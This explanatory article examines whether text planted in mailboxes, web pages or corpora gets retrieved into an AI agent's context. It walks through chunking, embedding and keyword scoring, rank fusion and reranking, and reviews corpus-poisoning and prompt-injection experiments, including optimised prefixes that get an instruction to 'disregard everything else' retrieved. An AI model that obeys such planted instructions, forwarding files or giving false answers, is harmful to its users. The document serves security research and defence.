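# Whether planted text is retrieved into an AI agent's context

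## From planted text to the model's context

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in outside content, such as an email, a web page or a shared document, that an AI system reads while working for someone else. A system that follows these instructions may forward private files, redirect a payment or give its user a false answer. The attacker needs no account on the system and no contact with its user. They only have to put the text where the system might come across it. The text has no effect until a search, or a choice the system makes, brings it into the model's context.

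### What an agent reads

The usual target is an AI agent, a large language model connected to tools such as a search function, a mail client, a file reader or a command line. The model runs in a loop. In the common version, called ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and names a tool, and the surrounding software runs that tool and adds the result to what the model reads on its next turn. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of turns. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested this kind of loop.

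The context is everything the model receives at one step: the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the user's request, passages fetched by a search, and the results of earlier tool calls. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a similar list in its engineering guidance and adds that the window holding all this is limited, while an agent in a loop keeps producing material that might go into it. A mailbox with ten years of messages will not fit, so only a selection of them can be included.

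The model receives whatever is chosen as one stretch of text. Developers can label an email as data, but no label guarantees that the model won't treat a sentence inside it as an instruction. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) first described the attack in *Not what you've signed up for* and traced it to the way that adding retrieval to a language model blurs the line between data and instructions.

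Attacks typed by the user are older than indirect injection. The user writes a prompt designed to get forbidden material from a chatbot or reveal the developer's hidden instructions. *PIPETTE* (2026) contrasts jailbreaks with indirect injection. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the request itself is harmful, so the model only needs to refuse. With indirect injection, the user wants something ordinary, but the planted text arrives mixed with data the task requires. The model has to ignore the planted text while still using the data.

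*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that an indirect attacker doesn't need access to the channel between user and agent, only the ability to place content somewhere in the agent's surroundings. This extends the attacker's reach, but the planted text may never enter the model's context. A message that the user types always enters it, whereas a message planted in a mailbox enters only if a series of conditions all hold.

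### One email among thousands

Suppose an office manager has 8,000 messages in her mailbox, and an attacker sends her one more. The email begins with some chat about a warehouse lease, and below that it has instructions to her AI assistant. Three weeks later, she asks the assistant when the warehouse lease ends.

The mail service has to accept the message and keep it, but a spam filter may stop it or the manager may delete it. Then the software that builds the search index has to add it, because searches usually run over the index and not the mailbox. At this point the attacker has only planted text, which is common. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google and the security firm Forcepoint both found planted instructions on public web pages. Some were pranks meant to change an assistant's tone, and others were meant to steal API keys (the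 passwords that programs use) or delete a user's files. These findings show that people plant text, but not whether any agent read it.

The agent also has to search the mailbox. It may instead look in the calendar or answer from what is already in its context. In some of Rashidi's runs, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, answered without calling any tools, so Rashidi needed an extra outcome category for them.

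If a search takes place, the email has to rank high enough to reach the model. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system first fetches relevant passages and then gives them to the model. The retrieval system scores the messages against the query and passes on only the k best, called the top-k. If k is 5, the planted email is retrieved only if no more than four of the other 8,000 messages score higher. The chat about the lease is the matching part of the email, which gets it retrieved, and the instruction part tells the model what to do.

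Planted text that ranks well may still not reach the model. Many systems pass the candidates through a reranker, a slower model that reorders them, or through a filter for suspicious text. Some shorten long documents, which can remove the instructions from an email. In one test, *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) capped each source in the model's prompt at 450 characters, but shortened the text so that both the opening and the tail containing the instruction survived. A system that kept only the first 450 characters could have delivered a harmless page. Other systems show the agent only senders and subject lines, so it reads the body only if it decides to open the message.

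For the attack to work, the model must then act on the planted instructions. Its context also contains the manager's question and four genuine emails, and it may answer her without following the instructions.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, wrote down a chain of this kind for shopping assistants, where a seller edits a product page so that the model will recommend the product. For each query they recorded three yes-or-no facts. S_r is 1 if the page was among the ten candidates from the first search, E is 1 if the reranker then put it among the five pages that the model reads, and S_g is 1 if the model's answer named the product. For an attack that works through the whole system,

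S_g = 1 ⟹ E = 1 ⟹ S_r = 1

A successful attack proves that the page passed every earlier stage, but finding out where a failed attack stopped requires a log of the stages.

### Exposure and compliance

Everything before the model's own reaction amounts to one event, exposure: the planted text enters the context. The exposure rate is the share of runs in which that happens. Compliance is the agent acting on planted instructions once exposed to them. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of runs in which the attacker reaches the goal. If a run counts as compliant only when the attacker reaches that goal, the three quantities fit together exactly:

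**ASR over all runs = exposure rate × compliance among exposed runs**

In probability notation, P(success) = P(exposure) × P(success | exposure). A model cannot act on text it never received, so every success requires exposure. The equation then follows from the definition of conditional probability, without any modelling assumption.

In an invented example, the office manager and her colleagues ask their assistants 1,000 questions, with the same planted email in every mailbox. The email enters the context in 50 runs, and the assistant follows its instructions in 20 of those. The exposure rate is 5%, compliance among exposed runs is 40%, and ASR over all runs is 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%. A researcher who skipped the search and pasted the same email into all 1,000 contexts might report an ASR of about 40% for the same model.

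The second factor has to be conditional on retrieval because the model never saw the planted text in the other 950 runs, so they don't measure whether it would obey. Counting them as resistance makes the model look 98% safe, even though it obeyed the planted text in 40% of the runs that retrieved it.

Taking the 40% compliance rate from another experiment is also risky, because the 50 exposed runs are the ones whose questions resembled the email. Perhaps a model is easier to lead when the email and the question share a subject, or perhaps genuine emails on the same subject make the planted one less persuasive. Either way, compliance measured with pasted-in text may not carry over. Changing the email can also affect both exposure and compliance. Still with invented numbers, suppose the attacker adds enough matching text to raise exposure from 5% to 40%. If compliance stayed at 40%, the ASR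 would rise to 16%, but if the added text buries the instructions and compliance drops to 15%, the ASR reaches only 6%. Yin and colleagues found a real conflict of a similar kind. The fixed override text that promoted pages most strongly once they reached the reranker also most often made a page drop out of the first search's results.

In Rashidi's tests, moving the planted text to a later tool lowered ASR mostly because the text reached the model in fewer runs, though ASR alone would suggest that the model had become far more careful. The tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 20 office tasks. The attack succeeded in 12 of 20 runs (60%) when the planted text was in the output of the first tool in the task's sequence, and in 4 (20%) when it was in the second tool's output. Rashidi sorted the failures into resistance, where the model received the text but did not act on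 it, and non-encounter, where the agent finished before reaching the text, judging by the number of tool calls. The text reached the model in 18 runs at the first position and 7 at the second. Compliance among these exposed runs was 67% at the first position and 57% at the second, but seven runs are too few to tell whether compliance changed.

Planted text can also reach the model's context without the attack succeeding. Zhou and colleagues picked 104 cases in which the planted page had ranked in the top five and gave the contexts to two small open models. They confirmed no case in which a model carried out the planted task, and left four undecided in each condition. This result is uncertain because the two planned human reviewers were unavailable and the team fixed its automated checks after looking at preliminary labels. Still, a study that measured only exposure would have counted all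 104 cases as successes for the attacker.

Some recent papers report the factors side by side. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), a study of planted documents, reports an end-to-end ASR, the share of queries for which the document entered the top five, and a conditional ASR. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies text that gets an assistant to store a false memory about its user. It defines success as the product of three indicators, each 0 or 1, for whether the assistant writes the memory, retrieves it in a later conversation and then uses it. Across 200 test cases aimed at an agent's actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the false memory only 15 times, too few to estimate conditional rates for the later stages well. The researchers therefore tested those stages separately and reported the results apart from the end-to-end rates.

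### Two routes into the context

The lease email took the route in which a retrieval system selects the text. The search component scores the texts in the corpus, the collection that the system searches, and passes the highest-scoring ones to the model, which plays no part in the selection. The attacker therefore needs text that resembles the query more than nearly everything else in the corpus does.

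On the other route, the agent navigates to the text by listing a folder and opening a file, following a link, or picking a message by its subject line. Rashidi notes that a file reader returns data only for the files the agent opens. This route seems to be becoming more common. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents* describes a move towards agents that keep lightweight identifiers and fetch the data behind them only when needed, and gives Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code as an example. An attacker using this route has to put the text where the task will already take the agent, or give it a title that looks worth opening. Web search often combines the two routes, since a search engine ranks the pages and the agent then decides which results to open.

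The likelihood of exposure also depends on who the attacker is. In *MetaPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish participants, who own information that the task needs, from bystanders, whose content the agent meets only by chance. They use this distinction to decide what counts as an attack (a supplier may set the amount on an invoice but may not ask for the user's password), but it also matters for exposure. If the agent must read a supplier's invoice before paying it, the supplier can count on exposure in that task, while whether the agent sees a stranger's message in the same mailbox depends on how the message is ranked.

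Sometimes a third party's text enters the agent's context without any effort to make it relevant to the user's request. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to collect money for a dinner from friends who have not yet paid. The agent reads the transaction history in Venmo, a payment app. It needs to see Stephen's dinner payment so that it doesn't bill him. William's payment for parking is irrelevant, but the same tool output includes it, along with anything William wrote in the note field. In their inbox example, a query for a bill can also return unrelated emails.

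### How the question arose

Greshake and colleagues saw from the start that delivery was a separate problem. They distinguished passive methods, which rely on retrieval, from active ones, such as emailing the text to someone whose assistant processes incoming mail. For passive methods, they mentioned that attackers could use search engine optimisation to push a poisoned website up the search results.

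Their own tests mostly bypassed search. In the applications they built, every tool returned prepared content and ignored unrelated queries. For Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, they used a browser sidebar that let the chatbot read whatever page the user had open, and hid the instructions in comments in that page's code. This let them test locally, without publishing live attacks for a search engine to find. Bypassing search was sensible for a first demonstration, where the surprising claim was that the model would follow planted instructions at all.

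One of their tests did involve selection. It targeted GitHub Copilot, which suggests code using snippets it collects from around the programmer's work. The injection worked but was very sensitive to context and lost much of its effect inside larger applications. The researchers noted that the algorithms composing Copilot's context were proprietary and asked for more research on whether the attack was feasible in practice.

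For the next few years, most studies measured whether models obeyed planted text. Benchmarks such as InjecAgent and AgentDojo deliver the hostile text through tool outputs or the task environment and, as Zhou and colleagues observe, do not isolate how the page containing it was selected. By 2026 several groups were identifying this as the gap. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues wrote that earlier studies "often avoid the hardest step", which is getting the text retrieved. Yin and colleagues call the older procedure "frozen context". The researcher swaps the attacked document into a fixed set of passages and reports whether the model followed the planted text, assuming without stating it that the document would have been retrieved without the researcher's help.

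## How a retrieval system picks what the model reads

Frozen-context studies skip retrieval, which happens in two stages. When a message or file arrives, software splits it into pieces and stores a numerical representation of each. When the user asks a question, the system turns it into one or more searches, scores the stored pieces, merges and reorders the results, and passes a few of them to the model. Planted text can drop out at any of these steps, usually through ordinary sorting rather than attack detection.

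### Splitting and indexing

Most retrieval systems search short stretches of a document, called chunks. One reason is that embedding models, which turn text into a list of numbers, accept limited input. Elastic, a search software company, gives a limit of 512 tokens for two such models (a token is a word or part of a word, around four characters in English). Another reason, according to Microsoft's guidance for its cloud search service, Azure AI Search, is that one list of numbers poorly represents a page on many subjects.

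Neighbouring chunks usually overlap, so a sentence at a boundary keeps some of the text around it. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide and Google Cloud's *Fine-tune RAG transformations* give default sizes, and Microsoft suggests a starting point.

| Source of the setting | Chunk size (tokens) | Overlap (tokens) | Longest passage certain to stay whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 800 | 400 | about 400 |
| Microsoft | 512 | 128 | about 128 |
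| Google Cloud | 1,024 | 256 | about 256 |

The last column follows from the other two. With fixed-size chunks, a new chunk starts every (size − overlap) tokens, so any passage no longer than the overlap fits entirely within at least one chunk. A longer passage may be split between chunks.

The system scores and returns each chunk separately, so a planted email works only if its instructions are in the same chunk as the text that matches the search. Suppose the attacker's email to the office manager is long, with the chat about the warehouse lease in the first chunk and the instructions in the second. A search about the lease may return the first chunk, which is harmless on its own, but the second chunk contains nothing about the lease and isn't retrieved.

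Some systems would keep the instructions together with text about the lease. Microsoft suggests adding a document's title to chunks from its middle so that they keep their context. If a mail system did this with subject lines, the chunk containing the instructions would also include a subject line about the lease. A system that uses search only to find a document, and then loads all of it, would also keep the two together.

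Some text never gets into the index. Azure AI Search keeps every chunk of a document by default, but it has a setting that keeps only the first few. Text beyond an embedding model's input limit can also be lost. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search* documents an older tool that OpenAI scheduled for shutdown in August 2026. It lists images inside documents among the tool's known limitations, so instructions in a picture would not have become searchable.

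OpenAI warns that search results may include content from a file for a short period after it is removed, so an administrator who deletes a planted document can't assume that the next search won't return it.

Filters can exclude text before any scoring. For example, OpenAI's service lets developers restrict a search to a date range or region before it compares meanings. If the manager's assistant searches only messages from the year the company signed the lease, the planted email never gets a score.

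### Forming the search query

The manager asks when the warehouse lease ends, but the system may search for different words. OpenAI offers automatic query rewriting, which in one example turns "I'd like to know the height of the main office building" into "primary office building height". Its older Assistants tool also split complex questions into several searches and ran them in parallel. Microsoft's *Semantic ranking in Azure AI Search* describes a feature that creates up to ten variants of a query, which may correct spelling or use synonyms. In Microsoft's agentic retrieval, a preview feature, a language model uses the conversation so far to plan the searches and can start a second round if the first results look weak.

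If the retrieval system rewrites the user's question before searching, the attacker has to match a query that they can't see and that the user may never have typed. Rewriting may remove a phrase that the attacker copied from a likely question into the planted text. But if the system runs extra searches, the planted text has more chances to rank well.

### Scoring by similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. Developers train embedding models so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The Assistants tool used 256 numbers per chunk, and the default model in Chang and colleagues' experiments produces 768.

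*Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) describes the standard design. One encoder turns the query into a vector (a list of numbers), another does the same for each passage, and the system looks for the passages whose vectors best match the query's. The system can index the passage vectors long before anyone asks a question.

The usual measure of a match is cosine similarity. For a query vector q and a passage vector p,

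**cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)**

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides by their lengths, so only their directions affect the result. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

OpenAI's guide illustrates this with the query "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 shares no words with the query, yet its cosine similarity is 65%. A sentence about eating a moon cake shares the most words with the query of the guide's three examples, but its similarity is only 28%.

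To get into the top k, a planted passage p has to satisfy one condition (ignoring ties):

**number of clean passages D with cos(q, D) > cos(q, p) is less than k**

This condition doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, so a huge archive with nothing on the subject offers little competition. Chang and colleagues call the score of the k-th best clean passage the corpus competition level. With k set to 5, it averaged around 0.64 in NFCorpus, a medical collection. In MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million short passages, it was as high as 0.82 for the queries where their planted text was not retrieved.

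Invented scores for the manager's question show why a bare instruction loses:

| Passage in the mailbox | Cosine similarity to the question |
|---|---|
| Landlord's letter about renewal | 0.81 |
| Summary of the signed lease | 0.78 |
| Colleague's question about moving out | 0.74 |
| Accountant's note on warehouse rent | 0.68 |
| Broker's offer of another warehouse | 0.62 |
| Quote for repairs to the warehouse roof | 0.55 |
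| Bare instruction to forward private files | 0.05 |

With k = 5, a passage has to score above 0.62 to be retrieved. The planted instruction is about forwarding files and the question is about a lease, so the instruction scores lower than even the passage about roof repairs. More forceful wording wouldn't help, because the score depends on closeness to the question. In Chang and colleagues' tests, instructions planted on their own never reached the top five.

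Adding a matching part raises the score, but the two parts then share one vector. As a rough model, treat the chunk's vector as a weighted average of one vector for the matching part and one for the instruction part, each of length 1. Let w be the matching part's share. Suppose the matching part alone has a similarity of 0.8 to the question, and the instruction part is at right angles to both the question and the matching part. Then

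**similarity of the whole chunk = 0.8w / √(w² + (1 − w)²)**

If three-quarters of the chunk is about the lease, the similarity is 0.76 and the email ranks third. If half is, the similarity falls to 0.57 and the email ranks sixth, just missing retrieval. At one quarter, the similarity is 0.25. The instruction has to share a chunk with the matching text to be retrieved, but it lowers that chunk's score.

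These figures show only the direction of the effect, because real embedding models process the whole chunk together rather than averaging two halves. Averaging is still a reasonable first approximation, since Chang and colleagues note that modern models often pool their tokens into a single vector. Google Cloud says that each chunk's embedding has a fixed capacity, and that squeezing 1,000 words into an embedding meant for 200 may lose details.

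A good matching part can outweigh the dilution from the instruction text. Chang and colleagues put one in front of various instruction texts, and similarity to the query rose from around −0.1 to as high as 0.76, even though they had written the matching part for a different instruction.

### Scoring by keywords

Many systems run a keyword search alongside the embedding search, which is called hybrid search. Keyword search helps find exact strings, such as an invoice number or a surname, that an embedding may not distinguish from similar ones. The usual scoring formula for keyword search is BM25, and its standard reference is *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework* (Robertson and Zaragoza, 2009).

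BM25 gives a passage points for every query word it contains. Rare words earn more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and passages longer than average get a discount. Clifton (2020), in *Probabilistic Retrieval Models*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the formula. Without a factor for words that the query itself repeats, it has this form:

**BM25 = sum over query words t of: weight(t) × (k₁ + 1) × tf / (k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / L_avg) + tf)**

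Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and L_avg is the average length in the corpus. The weight grows with the word's rarity. The developer sets k₁, which controls how quickly repetition stops paying, and b, which controls the discount for length. (The k in k₁ has nothing to do with the k in top-k.)

The software package Elasticsearch sets k₁ to 1.2 by default, according to the engineering blogger Bhayani. With that setting, in a passage of average length, one occurrence of "lease" multiplies the word's weight by 1, three occurrences by 1.57 and ten by 1.96. The multiplier never exceeds 2.2, so filling an email with the word "lease" has limited value.

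The score also falls as a passage gets longer. With b at 0.75, a common choice, a single occurrence of a query word counts for 0.71 in a passage of twice the average length, compared with 1 in a passage of average length. The instruction part therefore lowers the email's score here too, because it adds length without adding query words.

The bare instruction contains neither "warehouse" nor "lease" and scores close to zero. A passage that an attacker writes purely to be close to the query's embedding has trouble only with keyword matching, because it may use few of the query's words.

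### Merging the lists

The system now has two rankings whose scores can't be compared directly. OpenSearch's *Reciprocal rank fusion* gives the example of a BM25 score of 12.4 and a vector similarity of 0.87, which measure different things on different scales. Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) ignores the scores and merges the rankings using only each result's position. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, found that the merged ranking consistently beat every individual system that went into it.

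For each list on which a passage appears, RRF adds one over its rank plus a constant. Microsoft's *Relevance scoring in hybrid search using Reciprocal Rank Fusion (RRF)* recommends a small constant such as 60, which gives

**RRF score = sum over lists of 1 / (60 + rank)**

A planted passage that ranks 1st by embeddings and 400th by keywords scores 1/61 + 1/460 = 0.0186. A genuine message in 5th place on both lists scores 2/65 = 0.0308 and ranks well above it. Any message that is 47th or better on both lists would also beat the planted one, since 47th place on both gives 2/107 = 0.0187.

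The planted passage drops out of the top five only if at least five genuine messages do well on both lists. If only three do, it comes fourth and is still retrieved. A message on only one list can't overtake it, because even first place there scores only 1/61 = 0.0164.

RRF also ignores how far apart passages are in cosine similarity. First place adds only 0.0003 more to a passage's score than second place, whether the planted passage won narrowly or by a wide margin. An attacker whose passage already tops the embedding list gains nothing by making it more similar to the query.

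Other systems keep the scores. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, rescales both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1 for each query and adds them with weights:

**combined score = α × embedding score + (1 − α) × keyword score**

Under this rule, a large lead in similarity can make up for a somewhat weak keyword match. OpenAI uses RRF but lets developers set the weights of the similarity and keyword rankings. Two products that both offer hybrid search may therefore rank the same planted passage quite differently.

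### Reranking

A passage's embedding is computed before the user asks the question, so comparing it with the query's embedding measures the similarity of two summaries made separately. A reranker instead processes the text of the query and passage together, so it can take account of whether the passage answers the question. The broker's offer of another warehouse is close in subject to the manager's question, but it doesn't give the date her lease ends.

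Azure's reranker scores each result from 0 to 4. Microsoft describes a 4 as a highly relevant document that answers the question completely, though it "might contain extra text unrelated to the question". A 1 answers only a small part of the question. Based on that description, planted text that only talks vaguely about leases should score low, while an email that states a plausible lease end date and then adds instructions could still score well.

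Reranking is slow and takes a lot of compute, so systems apply it only to the best candidates from the first search. Azure sends the top 50 to the reranker, which can't retrieve more from the corpus. Planted text ranked 51st after merging is therefore excluded, even if the reranker would have scored it highly.

The order within those 50 can change a lot. In Microsoft's documentation of a search for cloud formation over water, the passage that ended up third had an RRF score of 0.0137, less than half the score of either passage below it. With a constant of 60, a passage ranked 13th on a single list would get that score (1/73). A planted passage with a middling RRF score could move up in the same way.

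Long texts also lose material during reranking. Azure first condenses each result into a summary of at most 2,048 tokens and ignores text beyond the input limit, but the application receives the stored text fields that its developer requested. Instructions near the end of a very long passage could therefore be left out of reranking and still reach the model.

### Cutting the list and filling the context

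The last decision is how many passages to keep, and products differ widely. OpenAI's retrieval service returns up to 10 results by default and allows 50. The Assistants tool passed up to 20 chunks to the GPT-4 models, while Thornton describes 3 to 5 as common in production. In the invented mailbox, the email with equal parts lease and instructions ranked sixth, so the model would see it if the system kept 10 passages but not if it kept 5. Keeping fewer passages also excludes genuine material, and OpenAI warns developers that limiting the number of results may reduce the quality of answers.

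A top-k rule sets no minimum score. If the manager asks about something that no message covers, the five nearest messages still go to the model, and a planted one may be among them despite a poor score. Some systems add a threshold. Cloudflare's search service merges the lists, removes chunks whose vector similarity is below a set value, and only then limits the number of results. If no chunk passes, it generates no answer. The Assistants tool also had a threshold, which was set to 0 by default.

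Finally, the selected chunks must fit within a token limit. The Assistants tool allowed 16,000 tokens of search results for the GPT-4 models, enough for twenty 800-token chunks, and returned fewer chunks if the total was too large. A sample configuration in *Vector Stores Configuration*, part of the documentation for the open-source AI server OGX, allows only 4,000 tokens. That fits seven full 512-token chunks, however many the search is set to return. The same configuration puts a heading above the results that gives the number of "relevant chunks" found, so any planted chunk among them is presented to the model as relevant.

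## What corpus-poisoning experiments achieved

In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds texts to a corpus, written so that a search will return them for chosen queries. Reported success rates range from 0% to 100%, and much of that spread comes from differences in experimental conditions. Success is far easier for an attacker who has a copy of the embedding model and can plant 500 passages than for one who sends a single email to an unknown system. Reaching the top 20 results is also easier than reaching the top 5.

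### Passages optimised for a known model

*Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested an attacker who had a copy of the embedding model, including its internal parameters, and a large set of sample queries. The attacker did not see the test queries, so the planted passages had to work on unfamiliar questions.

They started from an ordinary passage and replaced its tokens one at a time. At each step they used the model's gradients, which estimate how the output would change if the input changed slightly, to find replacements that would bring the passage closer to the sample queries. They were looking for the passage a with the highest value of

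**average over sample queries q of E_q(q) · E_p(a)**

where E_q and E_p are the encoders for queries and passages. To plant several passages, they grouped similar queries together and built one passage for each group. The finished passages read like strings of unrelated words.

An attack on a query counted as successful if at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results. The main tests used MS MARCO and Natural Questions, a question set with a corpus of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages.

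The results depended heavily on the embedding model. With Contriever, trained without labelled pairs of questions and passages, a single planted passage reached the top 20 for 84.2% of the unseen questions in Natural Questions. Ten passages raised that to 98.1%. DPR-nq, trained on labelled pairs from Natural Questions, never returned the single passage, and with 50 planted, it returned at least one for only 18.8% of questions. With 500 passages, still under 0.02% of the corpus, all five models returned at least one for at least half the questions.

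Passages built from Natural Questions also worked in other corpora. When Zhong and colleagues put 50 of them into FiQA, a collection of financial questions and answers, Contriever returned at least one for 94.1% of queries. The passages were jumbled words optimised on general-knowledge questions, so they probably exploited a weakness in the model rather than matching the subject. The same passages had a success rate below 0.5% against close relatives of the model they were built for, and zero against other model families.

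None of these passages carried a message. In a further test, the researchers started each passage with a fixed false political claim and optimised only the remaining tokens. This is the closest of their tests to indirect prompt injection. Contriever's rate fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one planted passage, and fell less, from 98.1% to 59.6%, with ten.

### What a second team could and could not reproduce

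In 2025, Li and colleagues reran the original code. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions queries for which a planted passage reached the top 20. The one-passage reruns are averages over five runs, but the 50-passage reruns were done only once because they took too much computing to repeat.

| Embedding model | 1 passage, original | 1 passage, rerun | 50 passages, original | 50 passages, rerun |
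|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 80.1 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5 | 48.4 | 80.9 | 96.0 |
| DPR-nq | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.8 | 7.0 |
| DPR-mul | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 1.0 | 34.3 | 34.5 |

Li and colleagues reproduced most of the figures. But for Contriever-ms, a version of Contriever with extra training on MS MARCO, the attack with one passage succeeded on nearly half the questions, where the original paper reported almost none. They suspected a misprint and wrote to Zhong and colleagues, but had received no reply when they published. A single misprint can't be the whole explanation, because the rerun gave higher success rates for this model in all six settings they compared. With 50 passages on MS MARCO, for example, the rate was 95.3%, compared with 34.9% in the original. For DPR-nq, the attack looked weaker in the rerun than Zhong and colleagues had reported.

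The new team also cut the time needed to build a passage from about four hours on one graphics processor to 15 minutes. The original code compared a passage with every query in a batch. The new team compared it with the batch's average vector, which has to be computed only once. This gives the same average similarity because the score is a dot product.

In a further experiment, the attacker had the corpus but no sample queries, and built passages whose embeddings were close to the average of groups of genuine ones. When planted passages amounted to 0.01% of the corpus, Contriever and Contriever-ms retrieved them for more than 80% of queries in both FiQA and ArguAna, a collection of arguments. In ArguAna, which has 8,674 passages, 0.01% is about one passage. The attack barely affected DPR-nq, DPR-mul or Dragon+, a stronger and more recent model.

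One possible reason for this gap is vector length. These systems rank by dot product instead of cosine similarity, so a passage with a longer vector scores higher at the same angle to the query. The planted passages for Contriever had vectors about five times as long as those of ordinary ArguAna passages (8.51 against 1.69). For Dragon+ they were only 8% longer. Li and colleagues present this explanation as an intuition that needs further study. If it is right, some of Contriever's extreme results would be less extreme in a system that ranks by cosine similarity.

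### Using the question as the matching part

A string of jumbled words can spoil a search, but it doesn't give a language model an answer to repeat. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) set out to create planted text that would do both. Their attacker chose a question and a wrong answer, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, and had GPT-4 write a short passage supporting that answer. The attacker then put the question in front of the passage to serve as the matching part. The false passage took the place of an instruction part.

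In the main version, the attacker knew the exact question but couldn't read the corpus or use the embedding or language model. The researchers tested 100 questions on each of three corpora, Natural Questions, MS MARCO and HotpotQA (5.2 million texts from Wikipedia). For each question, they planted five texts and the system retrieved five passages.

Zou and colleagues compared this recipe with simpler ones, using Contriever as the embedding model and Google's PaLM 2 as the language model. Each cell below gives the share of the five retrieved texts that were planted, followed by the share of questions that PaLM 2 answered as the attacker wanted.

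| What the attacker planted | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% / 3% | 100% / 6% | 100% / 2% |
| The false passage alone | 48% / 69% | 99% / 100% | 36% / 57% |
| The question and the false passage | 96% / 97% | 100% / 99% | 89% / 91% |
| An instruction that quotes the question | 73% / 62% | 99% / 93% | 75% / 71% |

One planted text among the five retrieved is enough to expose the model, so the share of places held by planted texts can understate how often the model is exposed. On Natural Questions, the false passage alone took 48% of the places but changed 69% of the answers.

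Planting only the question filled every place but achieved almost nothing, because the text contained no answer. The false passages did quite well without any matching part because they were already about the question's subject. The texts in the last row are the closest to prompt injection, since they contained an instruction to give a particular answer. Quoting the question in that instruction was enough to fill roughly three-quarters of the places or more.

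Five planted texts also displace genuine ones from the context. When the researchers varied how many of the five retrieved passages were planted, the attack worked better as the number rose. They suspect that with only a few planted texts, the model can still find the right answer in the clean passages. Results with a single planted text support this. Chang and colleagues found that the question-plus-passage recipe succeeded 58% of the time on Natural Questions when the attacker planted one text and LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model, wrote the answers. Zou and colleagues had reported 97% for the same model and corpus with five planted texts.

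The choice between dot product and cosine similarity hardly affected the main version of the attack, but it mattered more for a variant that optimised the text using the embedding model's parameters. On MS MARCO, the variant's text took 94% of the places under dot product and 76% under cosine similarity, so access to the parameters helped less when the score ignored vector length.

In a larger test, Zou and colleagues split a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia into 21 million texts and planted five for each question. The attack still succeeded on 95% of the questions from Natural Questions. With a ReAct agent that chose its own searches, success fell to 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS MARCO. The agent's searches may have matched the planted question less closely, but these figures combine retrieval with the agent's use of the text.

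Other researchers soon sought less conspicuous attacks. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one planted text per query. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues also used a single document and criticised multi-document attacks as easy to notice.

### One planted text in eleven collections

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, by a different Chang, contains the most direct test of whether a search will return a planted instruction. Chang and colleagues picked 100 queries from each of 11 collections in BEIR, a standard benchmark for search systems. For each query, they planted one text in the corpus and checked whether it appeared in the top five results.

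The attacker in these experiments couldn't read the corpus or see inside the embedding model, but could submit any text to that model and get its vector back, and knew the query in advance. The instruction part of the planted text was always the same. It told the language model to disregard everything else and give one fixed answer, so it was unrelated to the subject of any query.

On its own, this instruction never reached the top five results in any of the 11 collections. That finding applies only to instructions unrelated to the query. Zou and colleagues' false passages were often retrieved without added text to match the query, because they were already on topic.

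Next, Chang and colleagues put the query in front of the instruction, as Zou and colleagues did with their false passages. This helped more on some datasets than others, and on ArguAna it succeeded for only around 20% of queries. But ArguAna may be an unfair test. Its queries are whole arguments averaging 193 words, while the comparison covered matching parts of up to 20 tokens, so the attacker may have been repeating only the opening of each query.

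The third method was black-box optimisation, which improves a text by trial and error without access to the model's internals. The attacker generates many short prefixes, measures how close each one brings the whole text to the query, and uses the best ones to guide the next batch. The prefixes don't have to make sense to a reader.

The table shows how often the planted text reached the top five with optimised prefixes of different lengths.

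| Collection | Content | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | Medical texts | 94.0% | 100% | 100% |
| SciFact | Scientific claims | 77.8% | 98.6% | 100% |
| DBPedia | Entries on people, places and things | 45.8% | 91.4% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | Multi-step questions | 11.4% | 80.4% | 100% |
| SciDocs | Scientific papers | 24.0% | 78.2% | 100% |
| FEVER | Claims for fact-checking | 10.2% | 62.4% | 99.8% |
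| Natural Questions | General questions | 7.0% | 48.8% | 98.6% |
| FiQA | Financial questions | 31.6% | 73.4% | 97.8% |
| TREC-COVID | Research on COVID-19 | 0.4% | 7.6% | 87.6% |
| ArguAna | Arguments | 1.8% | 16.6% | 77.5% |
| MS MARCO | Web passages | 7.9% | 35.3% | 74.0% |

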